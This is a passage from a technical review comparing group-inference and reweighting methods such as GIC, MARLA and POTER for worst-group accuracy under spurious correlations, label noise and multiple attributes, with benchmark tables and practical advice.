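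These comparisons hold within Han and Zou's own implementation, and other implementations can give very different results. Garg and colleagues list 87.3% for EIIL on Waterbirds, a figure they took from earlier papers, while Han and Zou list 77.2%. This ten-point difference is larger than any difference in the table between ways of inferring groups.

### How later papers use GIC's results

Three papers from 2026 discuss GIC, but none re-ran it on the standard benchmarks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* takes baseline results from the original papers when available, and its figures for GIC are identical to Han and Zou's. Garg and colleagues cite GIC but leave it out of their experiments.

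In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use an asterisk to mark the baselines they reproduced. GIC has no asterisk, and its figures again match the originals. They report GIC only in their comparison of methods that may use validation group labels to choose settings, not in their tests without such labels or on their two additional benchmarks and two sets of patient records. These later tables therefore add no independent evidence about how well GIC works.

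Copying results can also lead to mistaken conclusions. The POTER paper found that group DRO does badly when training labels are wrong, and suggests that GIC shares this weakness because group DRO is part of its training pipeline. But the GIC results it reports come from training with Mixup, which does not use group DRO. GIC with Mixup may be sensitive to wrong labels too, but testing group DRO does not show whether it is.

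### Newer methods

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method, MARLA, that needs neither comparison data nor inferred groups. It corrects an ERM model in four steps:

1. Train the ERM model on 80% of the training set.
2. Apply it to the other 20% and weight each example by exp(s(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the model's probability for the correct label and s controls how strongly the weights favour hard examples.
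3. Find the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the model's outputs that depends only on those directions, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

When Gourabathina and colleagues adjusted the whole final layer instead of only a few directions, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.1% to 82.0%.

POTER uses a second dataset but needs its group labels. It takes the validation images from minority groups as a reference set. Within each class, it then uses optimal transport to match the training images to the reference images with the smallest total squared distance between their features. This gives each training image a score fᵢ, which measures how that total would change if the image had more weight. POTER weights each image in proportion to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are, and trains a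 single model on the weighted data.

On Waterbirds, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 6.3 for landbirds on water, compared with 1.9 and 0.3 for the two majority groups. Matching matters because it limits how many training images can be paired with the same reference image. Weighting images by their distance to the nearest reference images instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.9% to 76.7%.

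Garg and colleagues' tree of classifiers, described in the previous section, uses no comparison data and no group labels. Its final prediction includes both a class and a branch. On Waterbirds, the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land, while GIC's recall was between 60% and 80%. On CelebA, the hard branch contained 73% of the blond men, while GIC's recall was above 80%. These comparisons are only approximate because the two papers measured the figures differently.

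The next table compares worst-group accuracy when each method's final model was selected with validation group labels (upper rows) and without them (lower rows). The GIC results use labelled comparison data and Mixup.

| Method | Second dataset | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With validation group labels* | | | | | |
| GIC | Comparison data | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
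| POTER | Reference set with group labels | 72.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| MARLA | None | 56.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| *Without group labels* | | | | | |
| GIC | Comparison data | 65.1% | 80.1% | 86.9% | 67.6% |
| MARLA | None | not reported | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| Tree of classifiers | None | not comparable | 88.0% | 86.1% | not reported |

MARLA's figure for coloured MNIST comes from the POTER paper, which lists an earlier version of the method called LEIA. Garg and colleagues tested their tree on a five-class version of coloured MNIST, so the tree's result is not comparable. MARLA and the tree also need some additional data, in the form of a validation set with class labels, to choose their settings.

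Without group labels, both newer methods beat GIC by eight to ten points on Waterbirds, even though the comparison data there have a very different group mix, which should favour GIC. On CelebA, where comparing the datasets reveals almost nothing about the groups, GIC does better than MARLA. It also leads the tree, but by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs.

GIC has its largest advantage on Coloured MNIST. A quarter of the dataset's labels are random, so the examples that are hard for an ERM model include many mislabelled ones. This probably explains the low score of the earlier version of MARLA, which also relies on hard examples. GIC's groups depend on how well the attribute predicts the label overall, so random errors are less likely to distort its attribute classifier.

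The lower rows also show why a fair test of GIC would need the same selection rule for every method. With validation group labels, JTT reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. When Gourabathina and colleagues instead chose its settings by worst-class accuracy, it reached 48.3%, below the 57.6% of their ERM model. GIC's results without group-based stopping are encouraging by comparison, but these papers include no test of GIC with worst-class selection.

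### Wrong labels

On most datasets, mislabelled examples are a problem for any method that defines groups by label and attribute, even if it predicts the attribute perfectly. In Waterbirds, a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird would be put in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. If 10% of the labels were wrong, about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would join this group, and about 50 of its 56 true members would remain. About 87% of the group would then be landbirds, and all four training methods would give them extra influence.

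The POTER paper tested several methods with randomly flipped training labels on Waterbirds. The figures for JTT come from earlier work.

| Share of wrong labels | JTT | Group DRO | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 56.5% | 72.9% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 54.3% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 52.2% | 85.3% |

POTER is more robust because a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird still looks unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, so it receives a low weight. This depends on the reference labels being mostly correct. When the training labels were clean but 30% of the reference labels were randomly flipped, POTER's worst-group accuracy fell to 82.5%.

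A GIC user could likewise check the inferred minority for mislabelled examples before training. On Waterbirds with 10% wrong labels, a sample of 50 inferred "waterbirds on land" would contain more than 40 landbirds, so the problem would be obvious.

### Several attributes and the wrong groups

A dataset can contain more than one spurious attribute, and balancing one can worsen the imbalance in another. Suppose that class 1 of the running example consists of waterbirds, and that young birds appear in 50 of its 450 majority images and in none of its minority images. If training gives the two backgrounds equal weight, young birds' share of the class's training weight falls from 10% to 5.6% (half of 50/450). Training would then do less to improve a model that already did badly on young birds.

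Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related result for group DRO. In any set of two or more groups, at least one can be omitted such that either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them does worse than ERM on the omitted group. Protecting known groups therefore doesn't guarantee protection for others, though the result doesn't imply that every omission is harmful.

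They also tested what happens when a user knows only some of the relevant groups. On CivilComments, they revealed one identity at a time and measured worst-group accuracy over all the identities. Group DRO scored 66.7% when the known identity was "Black", 62.9% when it was "LGBTQ" and 63.3% when it was "Muslim". MARLA used the known identity only to choose settings, and its scores varied less, from 65.2% to 66.8%. The differences are modest, since group DRO's scores varied by up to four points between runs.

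Choosing settings with incomplete group information had larger consequences on GRACE, a registry of heart patients. The worst group was defined by age and sex together, but only one of the two was available for choosing each method's settings. With age alone, ERM scored 91.1%, MARLA 92.6% and JTT 86.4%, while several other robust training methods scored below 60%. Robust training can therefore do worse than ordinary training (ERM) when the groups used to select the model leave out a relevant attribute.

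GIC predicts one binary attribute, so it has a similar limitation. On CivilComments, Han and Zou reduced the eight identities to a single attribute, whether a comment mentions any of them. GIC still scored 72.5% across the 16 evaluation groups, almost the same as Mixup with true groups. This may be weak evidence that GIC can handle several attributes, because the main imbalance in CivilComments is between toxic and non-toxic comments. Gourabathina and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 63.2% to 67.8% by retraining the final layer with balanced classes, without any information about identities.

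### Minority groups that change

All these methods also depend on the minority group looking similar in training and in use. The 56 waterbirds on land in the training set might all appear in forests, while users photograph waterbirds in car parks. Better group inference would find the 56 images and upsampling would repeat them, but the training set would still have no waterbirds in car parks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* studies such changes within minority groups. POTER's problem setting excludes them because it assumes that only the groups' shares change.

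Mixup could help a little by combining birds and backgrounds in new ways, but it can only use backgrounds already in the training set. If the comparison data contain the new backgrounds, a more direct solution is to label some of those images and add them to the training set.

### When comparison data is worth its cost

GIC adds little computing time, so most of the extra work is in collecting a second dataset and checking the inferred groups. Whether that work is worthwhile depends mainly on what data and labels are already available.

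- If a labelled validation set with a different group mix already exists, GIC is cheap to try. Mixup is the best-supported choice for the final step, and a method such as MARLA provides a useful baseline.
- If there is reason to think that an ERM model relies on the core feature, labelled comparison data may be worth collecting. JTT, MARLA and the tree of classifiers all depend on the minority being hard for such a model. Comparison data can reveal the attribute without this assumption, although the benchmarks above do not test this case.
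- If the second dataset has no class labels, GIC is harder to justify, because its unlabelled objective does not reliably favour the spurious attribute. DivDis, with a few labels to choose between its heads, is a reasonable alternative when the new data break the correlation.
- If the two datasets have nearly the same group mix, a method that needs only the training set and a validation set is a better starting point.
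- If someone can name the attribute and label it, a small reference set may be more valuable than a large comparison set. With about 60 reference images from the minority groups, POTER reached 89.8% on Waterbirds, though it also used the full validation set's group labels to choose its settings.
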